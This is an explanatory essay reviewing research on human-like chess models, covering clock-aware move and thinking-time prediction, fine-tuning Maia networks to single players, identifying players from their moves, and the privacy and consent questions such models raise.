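The clock-aware model led Maia-3 by 4.92 points when under 5% of the time was left. But Maia-3 trained only on blitz, and about 80% of the clock-aware model's overall lead comes from bullet and rapid games. On the blitz positions that Maia-3's filters exclude, the lead works out to only about 0.9 points, including opening moves.

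To find out how much of their model's lead depends on the clock, Dziwniel and Lu replaced the clock times and recent thinking times in each position with those from a random position at the same time control. This removed 4.3 points of the 4.9-point lead in the last 5% of the time.

That test probably overstates how much the clock adds. A false clock is worse than no clock, because the model may predict moves for a player with three seconds left as if the player had forty. The smaller network lost only 2.45 points when it had no clock. The two networks differ in size, but the comparison suggests that about half of the lead over Maia-3 in scrambles comes from the clock input. Much of the rest may come from training on hurried moves and bullet games. Training Maia-3 with and without the 30-second filter would directly measure how much the filter hurts its predictions, but Dziwniel and Lu did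 not run that experiment.

### The same position with a different clock

To compare the networks' mistakes with people's, Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from both smaller networks at a temperature of 1. They used Stockfish to measure how much worse each move was than the best one, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). People lost an average of 60 centipawns per move with more than half their time left, and 136 with under 5% left.

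The clock-aware network stayed within a few centipawns of the human average at every stage. The network without the clock was too weak when there was plenty of time and 14.9 centipawns too strong in the last 5%, as we would expect if it blended calm and hurried play.

In the next experiment, the researchers kept the position fixed and changed only the clock. They used 183,426 positions that people had faced in real time trouble. For each one, they ran the clock-aware network once with the true times and once with comfortable ones. The results for positions with under 5% of the time left were:

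| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware network, true times | 11.4% |
| Clock-aware network, comfortable times | 9.0% |
| Network without the clock | 9.5% |

Over 20 hurried moves, the clock-aware network would blunder 2.3 times on average and the other network 1.9 times. The paper gives no threshold for a blunder, so these rates can be compared only with each other. They also don't show whether the clock-aware network blunders in the same positions as people, or makes the same blunders there.

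The researchers took a separate sample covering all stages of the clock and lowered the remaining time step by step. The network's blunder rate rose from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left.

The board and the ratings stayed the same, so only the time inputs can have changed the network's blunder rate. The comfortable setting changed both the clocks and the recent thinking times, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

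The network's response to a change in the clock is much weaker evidence about people than about the network itself. The network learned from games in which nobody assigned the remaining time at random. Players often run short because the game has been difficult, and some run short far more often than others. The network has no input for the player's identity, so it learns how players who are short of time differ from players who aren't, whatever the reason. When the clock input shows plenty of time, the network predicts what people with plenty of time tend to play in such positions. The player who actually faced the position might not have played that way with an extra minute.

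In a 2016 study, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position. This is probably because people think longer when they don't know what to do. A network trained on those games could correctly predict that blunders are more common after long thinks, but that wouldn't mean players should think less. To measure how the clock affects one person, researchers would have to randomly vary how much time the same players get.

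There is good reason to believe that hurry causes mistakes, and the size of the effect in the network may be about right, but the experiment can't confirm this.

### Predicting how long a person thinks

A bot that imitates people also needs a way to set how long it waits before each move. Allie can use its predicted thinking time for this, as well as for setting the length of its search. It predicts the time from the moves played so far. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error for each move, (predicted time − actual time)².

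The predictions had a correlation of 0.697 with human thinking times, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring 0.697 gives about 0.49, so the predictions account for roughly half of the variation in thinking time.

Allie tends to predict less time than people take, especially when they think for a long time. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* points out that players make most blitz moves in under five seconds, which pulls the predictions down. Squared error also rewards predicting the average. If people take two seconds in nine cases out of ten and 30 seconds in the tenth, the best single prediction is 4.8 seconds, more than twice the usual time but far short of 30 seconds.

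Some players noticed that Allie waited unnecessarily. One, rated 1998, found it strange that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination, because a person would have planned the capture and played it at once.

Dziwniel and Lu addressed these problems by changing the prediction in two ways. Their network gives a probability for each whole number of seconds up to 120, so it can represent that a player usually takes two seconds but occasionally takes thirty. It also makes a separate prediction for each possible move, so it can predict a short time for an obvious recapture and a long time for a risky sacrifice in the same position.

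The average error was 2.33 seconds with time information and 3.45 without it. For the first figure, the network was given the move the person had played. When it instead averaged over the moves it rated as likely, the error rose only to 2.43 seconds, so most of the improvement came from the time information.

The difference between the two networks matters most in a time scramble. When people had under 5% of their time left, they took 1.2 seconds per move. The clock-aware network predicted 1.3 seconds on average, and the other network predicted 3.1. With nine seconds left and no added time, a bot that took 3.1 seconds per move would run out of time during its third move, while a person moving every 1.2 seconds could play seven moves.

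The clock also helps to predict who will win, because a player with a winning position can still lose on time. The clock-aware network predicted the result correctly from 64.9% of positions, compared with 60.8% for the other network.

### Lichess games and human judges

All of these games come from Lichess, and people may use their time differently on other sites or at a real board. The clock times are in whole seconds, which is coarse for moves that take 1.2 seconds on average. The results on blunders and thinking time are based on a single training run of each network.

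Dziwniel and Lu did not test whether people find their model's play more human. A better match to human blunder rates may be hard to notice over one game, while a single odd pause may be obvious.

The closest evidence is a survey that Allie's developers gave players after their games. In it, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for the nearest Maia. All the players knew they were playing a bot, and Allie differed from Maia in more than its timing. Both teams of researchers suggest a future blind test in which players would not know whether their opponent was a person.

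## Fine-tuning a model to one player's games

Two players with the same rating may choose different moves in the same position with the same time left. A model of 1500-rated players can only predict how often players in that group choose each move. Training a model on one player could raise the maximum accuracy, but only if that player's choices differ from the group's and are regular enough to learn.

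McIlroy-Young and colleagues fine-tuned one of the nine Maias on a single person's games, meaning they continued its training on that smaller, more specific set. Each person got a separate network. The team did not expect much improvement, because each Maia had already learned from millions of games and it was far from clear that one player's habits were distinctive enough to improve on that.

In the final 2022 paper, these personal models match 4 to 5 percentage points more moves than the best group model for each player. *Learning Personalized Models of Human Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version, reported a gain of about 13 points, from about 50% of moves matched to 64%. The final figure is more reliable, but the 2020 version is still useful for its detailed account of how the team chose the method, because the final paper reached the same conclusions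 about the design.

### The players and their games

The 2022 evaluation covers 400 players, each with at least 20,000 games on Lichess. The researchers sorted them by number of games into groups of 295, 86 and 19. They had chosen the design using other players, so they could not have tuned it to these 400.

The researchers divided each player's games into a training set, a validation set for comparing designs and a test set for the final score. They also held back the player's games from a later month. In the 2020 version, the first three sets were a random 80%, 10% and 10% split. One player rated 1100, for example, had 44,859 games, of which 35,889 went into training and 4,485 into each of the other two sets. The training program discarded the opponent's moves because the network was supposed to imitate only the chosen player.

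Splitting by game keeps all the moves of a game in the same set. Shuffling single positions instead could have put move 20 of a game in the training set and move 21 of that game in the test set.

But different games still share positions. The 1100-rated player had White in roughly 22,000 games, all from the same starting position, and about 18,000 of them were in the training set. If this player nearly always opens with the king's pawn, the network will predict the first move of nearly every test game correctly. Those predictions reflect a real habit, but they are little evidence of how the player decides in an unfamiliar position.

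The overlap shrinks as games branch out, but it stays above 10% until about ply 20. The usual practice of dropping the first ten plies therefore removes only part of it, since the player has often seen the positions between plies 11 and 20 before.

Familiar opening positions can account for much of the gain from fine-tuning. Suppose a quarter of the tested moves come from such positions, and a personal model gains 15 points on those and 2 points on the rest. The average gain is 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 2, or about 5 points, even though the model has learned little beyond the player's openings. An overall figure can't rule this out, so the results have to be broken down by phase of the game.

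### Which parts of the network to retrain

A network processes a position through a series of layers, and the last ones score each move. When people adapt a network to a new task, they often freeze the early layers and retrain only the last ones, which leaves fewer weights to learn from a small data set. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried freezing the network at nine points, and also not freezing it at all. At each point, they compared starting the retrained layers from Maia's weights with starting them from random ones.

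They reported the full comparison for one player, who was rated near 1900 and had 47,207 training games. The starting model was Maia 1900.

| Layers retrained | Starting from Maia's weights | Starting from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (Maia 1900 unchanged) | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Last layer | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Last two layers | 60.7% | 60.4% |
| Last two layers and two blocks | 64.4% | 63.2% |
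| All but the earliest stage | 67.9% | 64.0% |
| All | **68.4%** | 62.8% |

When fine-tuning starts from Maia's weights, accuracy rises each time more of the network is free to change. So capturing a player's habits requires changing how the network processes the position, as well as how it weights the moves at the end.

Starting the last two layers from random weights makes almost no difference, since tens of thousands of games are enough to relearn them. Results get worse as the random weights extend into earlier layers, and are 5.6 points lower when the whole network starts from random weights. Most of what Maia contributes is therefore in its earlier layers, which presumably hold general knowledge of how pieces interact and which moves people consider.

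The percentages are suspiciously high. The bottom right figure comes from a network trained only on one person's games, yet it is more than eight points above the figure for Maia 1900, which was trained on 12 million games. That would be easier to understand if many test positions closely resembled training positions. The gain in the final paper is about a third of the gain in 2020, so whatever raised the early scores probably raised these too. The ranking of the designs is better evidence than the size of the gaps between them.

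The researchers then compared four designs on 30 players. The designs differed in whether part of the network was frozen and whether the trained weights started out random or pretrained. Starting from Maia's weights and retraining the whole network worked best by a wide margin.

The remaining choices mattered less. Maia's training had used batches of 1,024 positions, but smaller batches worked better for training on one player, and the team settled on 256. Accuracy stopped improving after about 130,000 steps, and they trained for 150,000, or 38 million positions. The average player in the 2020 data had 1.7 million positions for training, so the network went through the average player's games about 23 times. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting, in which a network gets better on its training games and worse on new ones.

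### The rating band of the starting model

The original Maias predict players near their own training band best, so the natural starting point for a 1500-rated player would seem to be Maia 1500. The team expected this too. They fine-tuned four different Maias to the same 1900-rated player:

| Starting model | All layers retrained | Only the last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 67.9% | 58.6% |
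| Maia 1500 | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Maia 1800 | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| Maia 1900 | 68.4% | 60.7% |

When all layers can change, the four results are within 0.6 points of each other, and they don't improve steadily as the starting model's rating gets closer to the player's. The main text of the 2020 version reports a wider gap of 3% between the worst and best starting models, but still describes the choice as unimportant. The team then used Maia 1900 for every player, including those rated 1200.

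Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 choose the same move in only 65% of positions, and Maia 1900 is clearly better at predicting the moves of 1900-rated players. Surprisingly, fine-tuning removes almost all of that advantage.

Skill still matters when modelling a person, but a player's games contain plenty of evidence of it, such as which tactics the player misses and which endings go wrong. With more than a million moves to learn from, the network can pick up the player's level from the games, so the starting model's rating label becomes redundant. The starting model still has to supply the knowledge that all nine Maias share.

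The right-hand column supports this explanation. When only the last two layers can change, training can't overwrite the early layers, which keep processing positions as they did for 1100-rated players. The model then scores about two points lower than one that started from the right rating band.

The rating a model starts from should matter when a player has too few games to overwrite it. Researchers who work with less data per player use the player's rating as a first guess. *Amadeus* (2026), for instance, keeps the base model frozen and starts each grandmaster's player vector from the vector for that grandmaster's rating.

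The detailed comparison covers a single strong player. A weak player would be a harder test of starting from Maia 1900, but there is some indirect evidence that doing so did not hurt the models of weak players. In the 2020 evaluation of 398 players rated from about 1100 to 2000, a player's rating explained only 0.4% of the variation in the personal models' accuracy. If Maia 1900 were a bad starting point for a 1200-rated player, the models of weak players should have been less accurate.

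### Where the gain comes from

The 2022 paper compares each personal model with whichever of the nine Maias best predicts that player's moves, so a personal model can't do better merely by matching the player's skill level.

A gain of 4 to 5 points over that baseline is large for this field. Choosing the right Maia for a player's level, instead of using Maia 1500 for everyone, adds about one point on average. On the blitz positions that Allie's developers collected, accuracy rose from 51.6% with the nearest Maia to 57.1% with Maia-3, after six years of better designs. Fine-tuning the 2020 network to one player improved its accuracy by nearly as much, although the figures come from different test positions and combining the two methods may not give the sum of their gains.

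In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues plotted accuracy against move number to check whether the personal models had simply memorised openings. Both the personal models and the Maias were most accurate in the opening, and their accuracy dropped quickly after it. But the personal models stayed clearly ahead of the Maias until the end of the game, long after test positions stop recurring in the training games, so familiar openings can't fully explain their lead.

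The researchers also sorted the moves by quality, as in the tests of the original Maias. Good moves were again easier to predict than bad ones, and the personal models were the most accurate at every level of quality, including blunders. Their accuracy was nearly the same whether the player won or lost.

A group model can predict a mistake only if many players of that level make it. A model fine-tuned to one player can also predict errors that look random in the group but are regular in that player. For example, one 1500-rated player may keep overlooking backward knight moves, while another keeps exchanging into lost endings. A coach could do more with a model that predicts such errors than with one that predicts only the mistakes typical of the rating.

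These breakdowns come from the version with the inflated overall gain, so the margins in them were probably too wide as well.

The gain could come from matching the player's strength and preferred speeds instead of their personality. A personal model trains on games at the speeds its player prefers and at exactly that player's strength, while each Maia trained on a mixture of speeds and on everybody in a rating band. Fine-tuning on games by similar players might therefore have helped too. The cleanest control would be to fine-tune Maia on the same number of games by other people with the same rating and preferred speed.

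The 2020 version reports a test that is nearly the reverse of that control. The team ran each personal model on 1,000 games from every rating level in the original Maia test collection. The personal models averaged 42%, worse than any of the Maias in any band. So what they had learned did not carry over to other players, as it should have if fine-tuning had just produced better models of online chess. The test mixed all the rating levels together, though, so part of the drop comes from players much stronger or weaker than the one modelled. The personal models can also be used to identify who played a set of games, which is better evidence because it would be impossible if they had learned only what players of the same level have in common.

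Players also differ in how predictable they are before fine-tuning. In the 2020 figures, Maia might match 45% of one player's moves and 55% of another's, and fine-tuning raised these rates to 61% and 74%.

### Games from a later month

A random split makes the test easier than real use. The network trains on games from before and after each test game, perhaps including games from the same evening. If a player took up a new opening in May, the network can learn this from the May games in the training set. A personal model used as a sparring partner has to predict games that the player hasn't played yet.

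The personal models did slightly better on games from the later month than on the ordinary test games, so splitting the games at random had not inflated their results. This doesn't show that future games are easier to predict, because the difference was small and the later games may have been played at different speeds or against different opponents.

The 2020 training data ran from January 2013 to March 2020, and some players were active throughout. A model trained on seven years of one person's games averages their earlier and later play, just as a group model averages different people. If the player gained 300 rating points in that time, the model may still predict mistakes that they no longer make. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) used only games from 2023 for the players they trained on, as a compromise between having enough games and allowing for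 such changes.

### Thousands of games for each player

The method's main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. With 1,000 games per player, the fine-tuned models were worse than the Maias they started from, and improvements appeared only at about 5,000 games.

It is uncertain how many games a player needs for fine-tuning to help. In a 2021 update to its account of the project, Microsoft Research put the average gain at over 4% for players with at least 10,000 games, and said the group models frequently did better below that number. But the median player in the 5,000-game group had only 2,432 games for training, so fine-tuning may help with fewer games than the group's name suggests. The safest reading is that fine-tuning needs at least a few thousand games and gives a dependable gain at around 10,000.

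Extra training on a player's own games can make predictions of that player worse. In a 2020 test of personal models on other people's games, almost all of the loss in accuracy occurred within the first 500 training steps, while the gains on the player's own games took much longer. At 256 positions a step, 500 steps cover 128,000 positions. A player with 1,000 games supplies only about 40,000, so the network would have gone through all of them three times by then. So the network probably loses some of Maia's general knowledge before the few available games have taught it enough about the player to make up for the loss.

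Very few people have played enough games to fine-tune a model this way. Tang and colleagues report that less than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which they estimate takes about 1,000 hours, or almost 25 weeks of full-time work. Each player in the 2022 evaluation had played 20,000 games, which at the same rate would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

Someone with 20,000 blitz games has probably also settled into fixed openings and habits, which makes them easier to model than a casual player whose game is still changing. So the gain of 4 to 5 points might not carry over to ordinary players, even if they had enough games.

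Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In 2020, training one personal model took 12 to 14 hours on a graphics processor that was already old, or 16 to 20 hours when four models shared the processor. Training 400 models four at a time would take one processor about 75 days. A chess site would also have to store a complete network for each user.

The team's first attempts to model grandmasters did not bring the same gains, even with plenty of games. They suspected that ordinary engines already predict the strongest players well, because those players so often choose nearly optimal moves. That would leave less for a model of human habits to add. Maia 1900 had also never trained on games by players near that level.

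Later developers have dealt with the second problem by training the network in stages. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) first trained a network on about a billion games by players rated 1800 and above, then on 26 million games by players rated at least 2200, and finally fine-tuned separate copies to 14 top players. The middle stage gives fine-tuning a starting point closer to those players. The large majority of players will never reach 5,000 games. For players with far fewer, Tang and colleagues instead adjust a short player vector inside a shared model, which can work with as few as 20 games.

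## Identifying a player from moves alone

Behavioural stylometry means identifying a person from their decisions. It tests whether models of single players have learned anything beyond what players of the same level have in common. The name comes from the study of writing style, which scholars use to work out who wrote an anonymous text.

The program receives games in which one player is unnamed, and it has to pick that player from a list of candidates. The team that built the personal models reused those models for this and also trained a separate network only to tell players apart.

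### Scoring the games with each candidate's model

McIlroy-Young and colleagues fine-tuned a network for each of 400 players. To identify who had played a set of test games, they ran all 400 networks on the games and chose the player whose network predicted the most moves correctly.

| Games available | All moves | After ply 10 | After ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
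| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

A random guess would be right 0.25% of the time. The networks do far better in every cell, although they were trained only to predict moves. The table also shows how much their accuracy depends on the opening, especially when there are few games.

### Why a small gain in prediction is enough

A personal model predicts its own player's moves only 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than other people's, but that difference can be enough to identify one player out of 400.

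Suppose the right model predicts 55% of moves and a wrong one 50%. In a game of 30 moves, the right model makes 1.5 more correct predictions on average, but the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 4, so the wrong model often scores higher by chance. Over 100 games, or 3,000 moves, the expected lead is 150 and the standard deviation is about 39. If every prediction were independent, a given wrong model would score higher than the right one about once in 20,000 tries, and the chance that any of the 399 wrong models did so would be about 2%.

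That is close to the reported accuracy, though partly by coincidence. Real models agree in most positions, which removes much of the luck from the comparison, but some rivals resemble the right player more than average.

The researchers also proved how many moves are always enough under similar assumptions. If the right model's accuracy is higher than the others' by a proportion ε, and there are *n* candidates, the method succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ when the number of moves *m* satisfies

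*m* > (24/ε²) × (ln *n* + ln(1/δ))

With accuracies of 50% and 55%, ε is 0.1. For 400 players and a 90% chance of success, the formula gives about 19,900 moves, or more than 600 games. The experiment needed far fewer, because a guarantee of this kind is conservative. The required number of moves grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising by only 56% when the pool goes from 400 to 40,000 players.

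Comparing the models' probabilities uses more of the evidence than counting correct predictions. Suppose there are two candidates, and before seeing the games we think them equally likely. The odds in favour of one of them are the probability that his model gives to all the moves, divided by the probability that the other's model gives to them. The logarithm of the odds is a sum over the moves:

ln(odds) = Σ [ln *p*(move | right player's model) − ln *p*(move | rival's model)]

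In *Amadeus*, which modelled eight grandmasters, the average term in this sum was 0.004365 nats (the natural-log units used for negative log-likelihood). Where the rival's model gives the played move a probability of 30%, the right model typically gives it about 30.1%.

| Moves | Total gap in nats | Odds for the right player |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (one game) | 0.13 | 1.14 to 1 |
| 300 (10 games) | 1.3 | 3.7 to 1 |
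| 3,000 (100 games) | 13.1 | about 487,000 to 1 |

One game is almost no help in identifying a player, but a hundred games seem to be enough. The calculation assumes that the gaps add up and that the average gap from the grandmasters' validation games also holds in the unknown games. It also assumes an average rival, because *Amadeus* averaged the gap over the seven wrong players. A rival who plays much like the right player is harder to rule out. If the gap to the nearest rival were a quarter of the average, 3,000 moves would give odds of only 26 to 1 in favor of the right player.

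The last row also assumes that the evidence equals its average, but real samples vary. If the models' probabilities are accurate and each move adds only a little evidence, the total has a standard deviation of √(2 × 13.1), or about 5 nats. An average rival would come out ahead of the true player in about one of every 200 comparisons, so about two of the 399 rivals would usually be ahead. A gap of 0.0044 nats therefore can't explain 98% accuracy among 400 players.

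The gap for those 400 amateurs was probably much larger. McIlroy-Young and colleagues report an average perplexity of 1.95 for the personal models after the opening, compared with 2.15 for Maia 1900. The difference is about 0.1 nats per move, over twenty times the grandmasters' gap. The figures are a little suspect, because the one for personal models in the opening is 0.92 and a perplexity can't be below 1. They may be average losses instead, in which case the gap is even larger.

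### Turning games into vectors

Identifying people with personal models requires thousands of games and a separate network for each candidate, and the program has to run every network on the unknown games. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues trained a single network that can handle any number of players, including players who were not in its training data, in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022, first presented in 2021).

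The approach comes from speaker verification, in which a program decides whether two recordings have the same speaker. The network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and it is trained to produce similar lists for games by the same person.

The model takes one player's moves from a single game, with the board before and after each move. Six blocks of layers, the same number as in the original Maia, turn each pair of boards into 320 numbers. A transformer then processes all the moves together, along with a signal marking each move's place in the game. The model averages the transformer's outputs and passes the result through a final set of layers to produce a vector for the game. A player's vector is the average of their games' vectors.

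Each training step used 800 games, 20 from each of 40 players, and a random stretch of up to 32 moves from each game. The training program compared every game with every player's average by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. It scaled the similarity with two learned numbers, *w* and *b*:

*S*(game, player) = *w* × cos(game vector, player's average) + *b*

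The loss for a game is

loss = −*S*(game, right player) + ln Σₖ exp(*S*(game, player *k*))

The loss is −ln *p*, as in move prediction, but here *p* is the probability that the game belongs to the correct one of the 40 players. The loss falls as the game gets closer to its own player's average and farther from the averages of the other 39. The program leaves the game out of its own player's average so that the game isn't partly compared with itself.

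The team trained the network on 63.7 million Lichess blitz games by 16,181 players rated between 1000 and 2000. To identify a player, they took 100 reference games by each candidate and 100 other games by the unknown player. They computed a vector from each set and chose the candidate whose vector was nearest to the unknown player's. In the main tests, they gave the network only the moves from move 15 onwards.

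| Candidates | Network, from move 15 | Simple baseline, from move 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95.3% | 47.8% |
| 2,844 | 86.0% | 24.4% |
| 9,465 | 73.7% | 17.1% |
| 41,184 | 54.0% | 8.5% |

The baseline involves no learning. It records the player's first five moves in the part of each game it receives, here moves 16 to 20, and averages these records over the games.

The personal models scored 55.2% on the same 400 players and the same part of the game. The network is therefore far better at identifying players, which its developers trained it to do, but unlike the personal models, it can't predict or play a move.

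The 86.0% in the second row comes from 578 players whose games the network had never trained on. It identified 85.3% of the players it had trained on, so it had learned how players differ in general instead of memorising particular people. Learning this requires training on many players. A version trained on only 400 identified 49.7% of the same 578.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of games and began to level off at about 50 reference games and 50 unknown ones. Even ten reference games gave reasonable results.

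### Openings or style

Players repeat their openings, and strong players often guess who is behind an anonymous account from its opening moves. A program could do the same without learning anything about how a person makes decisions.

On whole games, a simple baseline that records only a player's first five moves identified 99.0% of the 400 players, while the personal models identified 98.3%. The personal models' score on whole games is therefore no evidence that they recognise anything beyond the opening. Among 2,844 candidates, the baseline scored 92.9% and the vector network 97.9%.

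The results on later moves are better evidence. Using only moves after ply 30 (move 15), the personal models still identified 55% of players from 100 games, and the vector network identified 95%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that only 0.02% of test positions at ply 30 had appeared in the player's training games.

But a new position can still show which opening it came from. Pawns move slowly and can't go back, so the pawn structure at move 20 often reveals the first few moves. The vector network seems to use these traces. When the researchers plotted strong players' vectors, computed only from move 15 onwards, players with the same favourite first moves clustered together.

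They also trained a version of the network only on moves from move 15 onwards. It identified 39% of 232 players, while the main network identified 99% on the same task. The researchers concluded that the main network probably uses what it learned about openings even when it is given only later moves. The comparison may overstate this effect, because many games end soon after move 15, which left the restricted version with shorter sequences to learn from. The restricted version still did about 90 times better than guessing, without any training on opening moves.

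A result in the paper's discussion of privacy casts doubt on the idea that each player has a single personal style. The researchers divided each player's games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn. On average, the vectors for a player's two groups of games were as far apart as the vectors of different people. Taking the reference games from one group and the unknown games from the other would be a much harder test of style, but the paper doesn't report the network's accuracy on such a test.

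The personal models can also identify players from their mistakes alone. McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated the identification using only moves that lowered the player's win probability by more than 10 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. They suggest that mistakes identify people better than any other moves do. The rise amounts to two or three players out of 400, so it's safer to say that mistakes work about as well as all moves together, even though the program had far fewer moves to go on.

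The test doesn't answer the objection about openings, however, because it seems to have included mistakes from the whole game. A player who regularly plays the same unsound gambit could be identified by that repeated opening mistake. The paper also reports that these mistakes make up roughly 35% of all moves, which is surprisingly high for errors of that size, so the set may contain many milder ones. Identifying players only from their mistakes after move 15 would be more informative.

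The size of a player's mistakes is much less useful for identifying them than their moves are. A simple classifier trained on the centipawns lost at each move, without the moves themselves, was never right more than 1.4% of the time. It appears to have classified one game at a time, which puts it at a disadvantage, but the result fits the idea that people are recognisable by which mistakes they make.

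Together, the results on later moves make it unlikely that memorised openings fully explain how players can be identified. But they don't separate a player's way of making decisions from the kinds of position their openings lead to. This distinction hardly matters for finding out who owns an account, but it matters a great deal to a coach who wants to know how the player thinks in positions outside their usual openings.

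### Rating, speed and period

A network could also narrow the list by estimating each player's rating. To check this, McIlroy-Young and colleagues restricted the candidates to players within the same 100-point band. From move 15 onwards, the network identified 97.6% of 297 players rated 1600–1699 and 92.5% of 522 players rated 1900–1999. Both are close to the 95.3% for 400 players of mixed ratings, so differences in rating can explain only a small part of the result.

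Nobody has made a similar check for time control. All the training games were blitz, which ranges from three to seven minutes per player. Someone who always plays three-minute games will make more hurried moves than someone who prefers seven, and the network may use that difference to identify them. A test among players who all use the same time control would show how much this matters.

The reference games and the unknown games were split at random, as in the tests of move prediction, so both cover the same months. This makes the task easier than recognising a player who has been away for two years.

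The researchers say that all their results for the personal models on the held-back games of December 2020 were qualitatively identical to the main ones, but they don't give the identification figures for those games. The players also had unusually steady ratings, because the selection excluded people whose ratings varied a lot.

### Strong players and grandmasters

To test how well the vector network generalizes, the team collected games by top-ranked players, including many of the world's best, on Lichess and Chess.com, the largest chess site. These players differed from the training players in strength, half of them came from another site, and their games covered all speeds.

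Using moves from move 15 onwards, the network identified 30.8% of 408 such players among 2,157 candidates. Guessing would be right about 0.05% of the time, and the simple baseline scored 3.9%. Adding 2,844 amateurs to the candidates lowered accuracy only to 30.1%, so the network rarely confuses strong players with amateurs but has much more trouble telling strong players apart.

With whole games, the baseline instead did better, identifying 65.1% of the strong players from their first five moves, compared with 55.4% for the network. The network had learned from amateurs which openings distinguish players, and experts may differ from one another in variations that amateurs seldom play.

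A network trained on 1,813 strong players identified 10.6% of the 408 players, about a third as many as the network trained on amateurs. The researchers conclude that strong players are harder to learn from. A large part of the reason is probably that the network had fewer players to train on, as the version trained on 400 amateurs also did badly on players it hadn't seen.

Models of individual grandmasters did somewhat better, though on an easier task. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model separately on the games of each of ten grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand. For nine of the ten players, the model trained on that player's games assigned a higher probability to the player's held-out games than the other nine models did.

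On average, a grandmaster's own model matched 48.3% of the player's moves, only slightly more than the 46.6% matched by the other nine models. It also assigned those moves a higher probability than the other models did in the opening, middlegame and endgame, with the largest gap in the opening.

Memorised openings could still explain this result, although Frisoni and colleagues argue that it rules them out. Their models read each game from its first move, so the opening that led to the endgame is part of their input. The games also run from 1984 to 2025, and opening fashions changed a lot in that time, so some of the models may partly be detecting a period. Getting nine out of ten right, with only ten candidates and a large set of games for each, is good evidence that grandmasters differ measurably, but it doesn't show that a program could find one among thousands.

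### Anonymity and second accounts

Many serious players have more than one account. A professional may use an anonymous one to try out openings before a tournament or to play without attracting attention. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that their method could link such accounts, on one site or across several, and so expose what a player is preparing or when they are online. They add that people with little power in society often depend most on anonymity. Because of these concerns, they said they might not release the trained model and the full training code.

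A chess site might want to use the same tool to enforce its rules, for example to find a banned cheat who has returned under a new name. The experiments don't show that it would work well for this. The "unknown" games always came from the same account as the reference games, whereas a real second account may use other openings and speeds. The right player was also always among the candidates. A site can't assume that, and a program that picks the nearest candidate will return a match even when the right player isn't among them.

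McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that the personal models could reject outsiders by requiring a minimum accuracy, below which the program names no one, but they report no error rates for this. Even a very low error rate would produce many false matches on a large site. If a program wrongly matched one pair of accounts in 10,000, comparing a new account with a million others would produce about 100 false matches and at most a few true ones. The method is therefore better suited to checking a particular suspicion than to searching a whole site, and even then a match would need support from other evidence.

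Shared accounts are harder still. Two people's games on one account might form two separate groups of vectors, but so do the games of one person who opens with both the king's pawn and the queen's pawn, and those groups are about as far apart as two different people's. The papers don't test the method on shared accounts.

The same weakness gives players some protection. The researchers recommend that someone who wants to keep two accounts from being linked play different openings on each. They admit this is far from ideal, because it puts the burden on the person who wants privacy and forces them to play openings they may not like.

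### Models that act like a particular person

A personal model can reveal who played a game, and it can also play in that person's place. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Mimetic Models*, call a program mimetic if it learns from one person's data and can simulate that person's behaviour in new situations. They separate four roles: the target, whom the model imitates; the creator, who builds it; the operator, who uses it; and the interactor, who deals with it. In chess, these could easily be four different people, and the target may not know that the model exists.

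The most immediate use for a model of a single player is preparing to face that player. An opponent could play hundreds of games against the model, take back moves to try alternatives, or use a strong engine to look for its weaknesses. Chess players have always studied their opponents' published games, so this isn't obviously unfair. But a model generalises from those games for the player, and may do so better than a person could. If only one player has such a model, the contest becomes less equal. McIlroy-Young and colleagues say it's still an open question whether practising against a model works better than ordinary study.

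Consent is also unclear. Players know their games are public, but agreeing to have them seen is not obviously the same as agreeing to be simulated. Simulation could also harm a player's reputation, since people may think less of a former champion if a model of them loses a simulated match. The paper argues that this risk can grow as models improve, because people blame the player for a model's mistakes only when the model is good.

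Players may consent to some uses of a model that imitates them. For example, a coach could let many students practise at once against a model of the coach, at a lower price than a real game. The students should still know whether they are playing the coach or the model.

The paper warns that a model trained on anonymised data can still reveal the person it imitates through its behaviour. The identification experiment shows how this could happen in chess. Someone who obtained an unnamed personal model could run it on the public games of many players and look for the player whose moves it predicts unusually well.

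## Modelling a player from few games

Twenty games contain about 800 of a player's moves. That is far too few to retrain a network with millions of weights, but it may be enough to set a hundred or so numbers. Several research groups therefore use one shared network and learn only a short player vector for each person, which shifts the network's predictions towards that person's moves.

The network supplies the general knowledge of chess, so the vector only has to record how this player differs from others. The method depends on the network having already learned how players differ.

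### Training on prototypes first

Maia-2 can already use such a vector, because it adjusts its predictions with one of eleven vectors of 128 numbers, one for each rating band. Tang and colleagues tried the simplest experiment, which is to give a new player the vector of their band and then train only that vector on the player's games. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 51.46% to 51.89% with 20 games and to 51.99% with 2,500.

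More games made almost no difference, so a shortage of games can't be the reason. Tang and colleagues think the problem is that Maia-2 learned to respond to only eleven vectors, each representing a level of skill. If the network never learned to connect a vector with a personal habit, adjusting the vector won't produce that habit.

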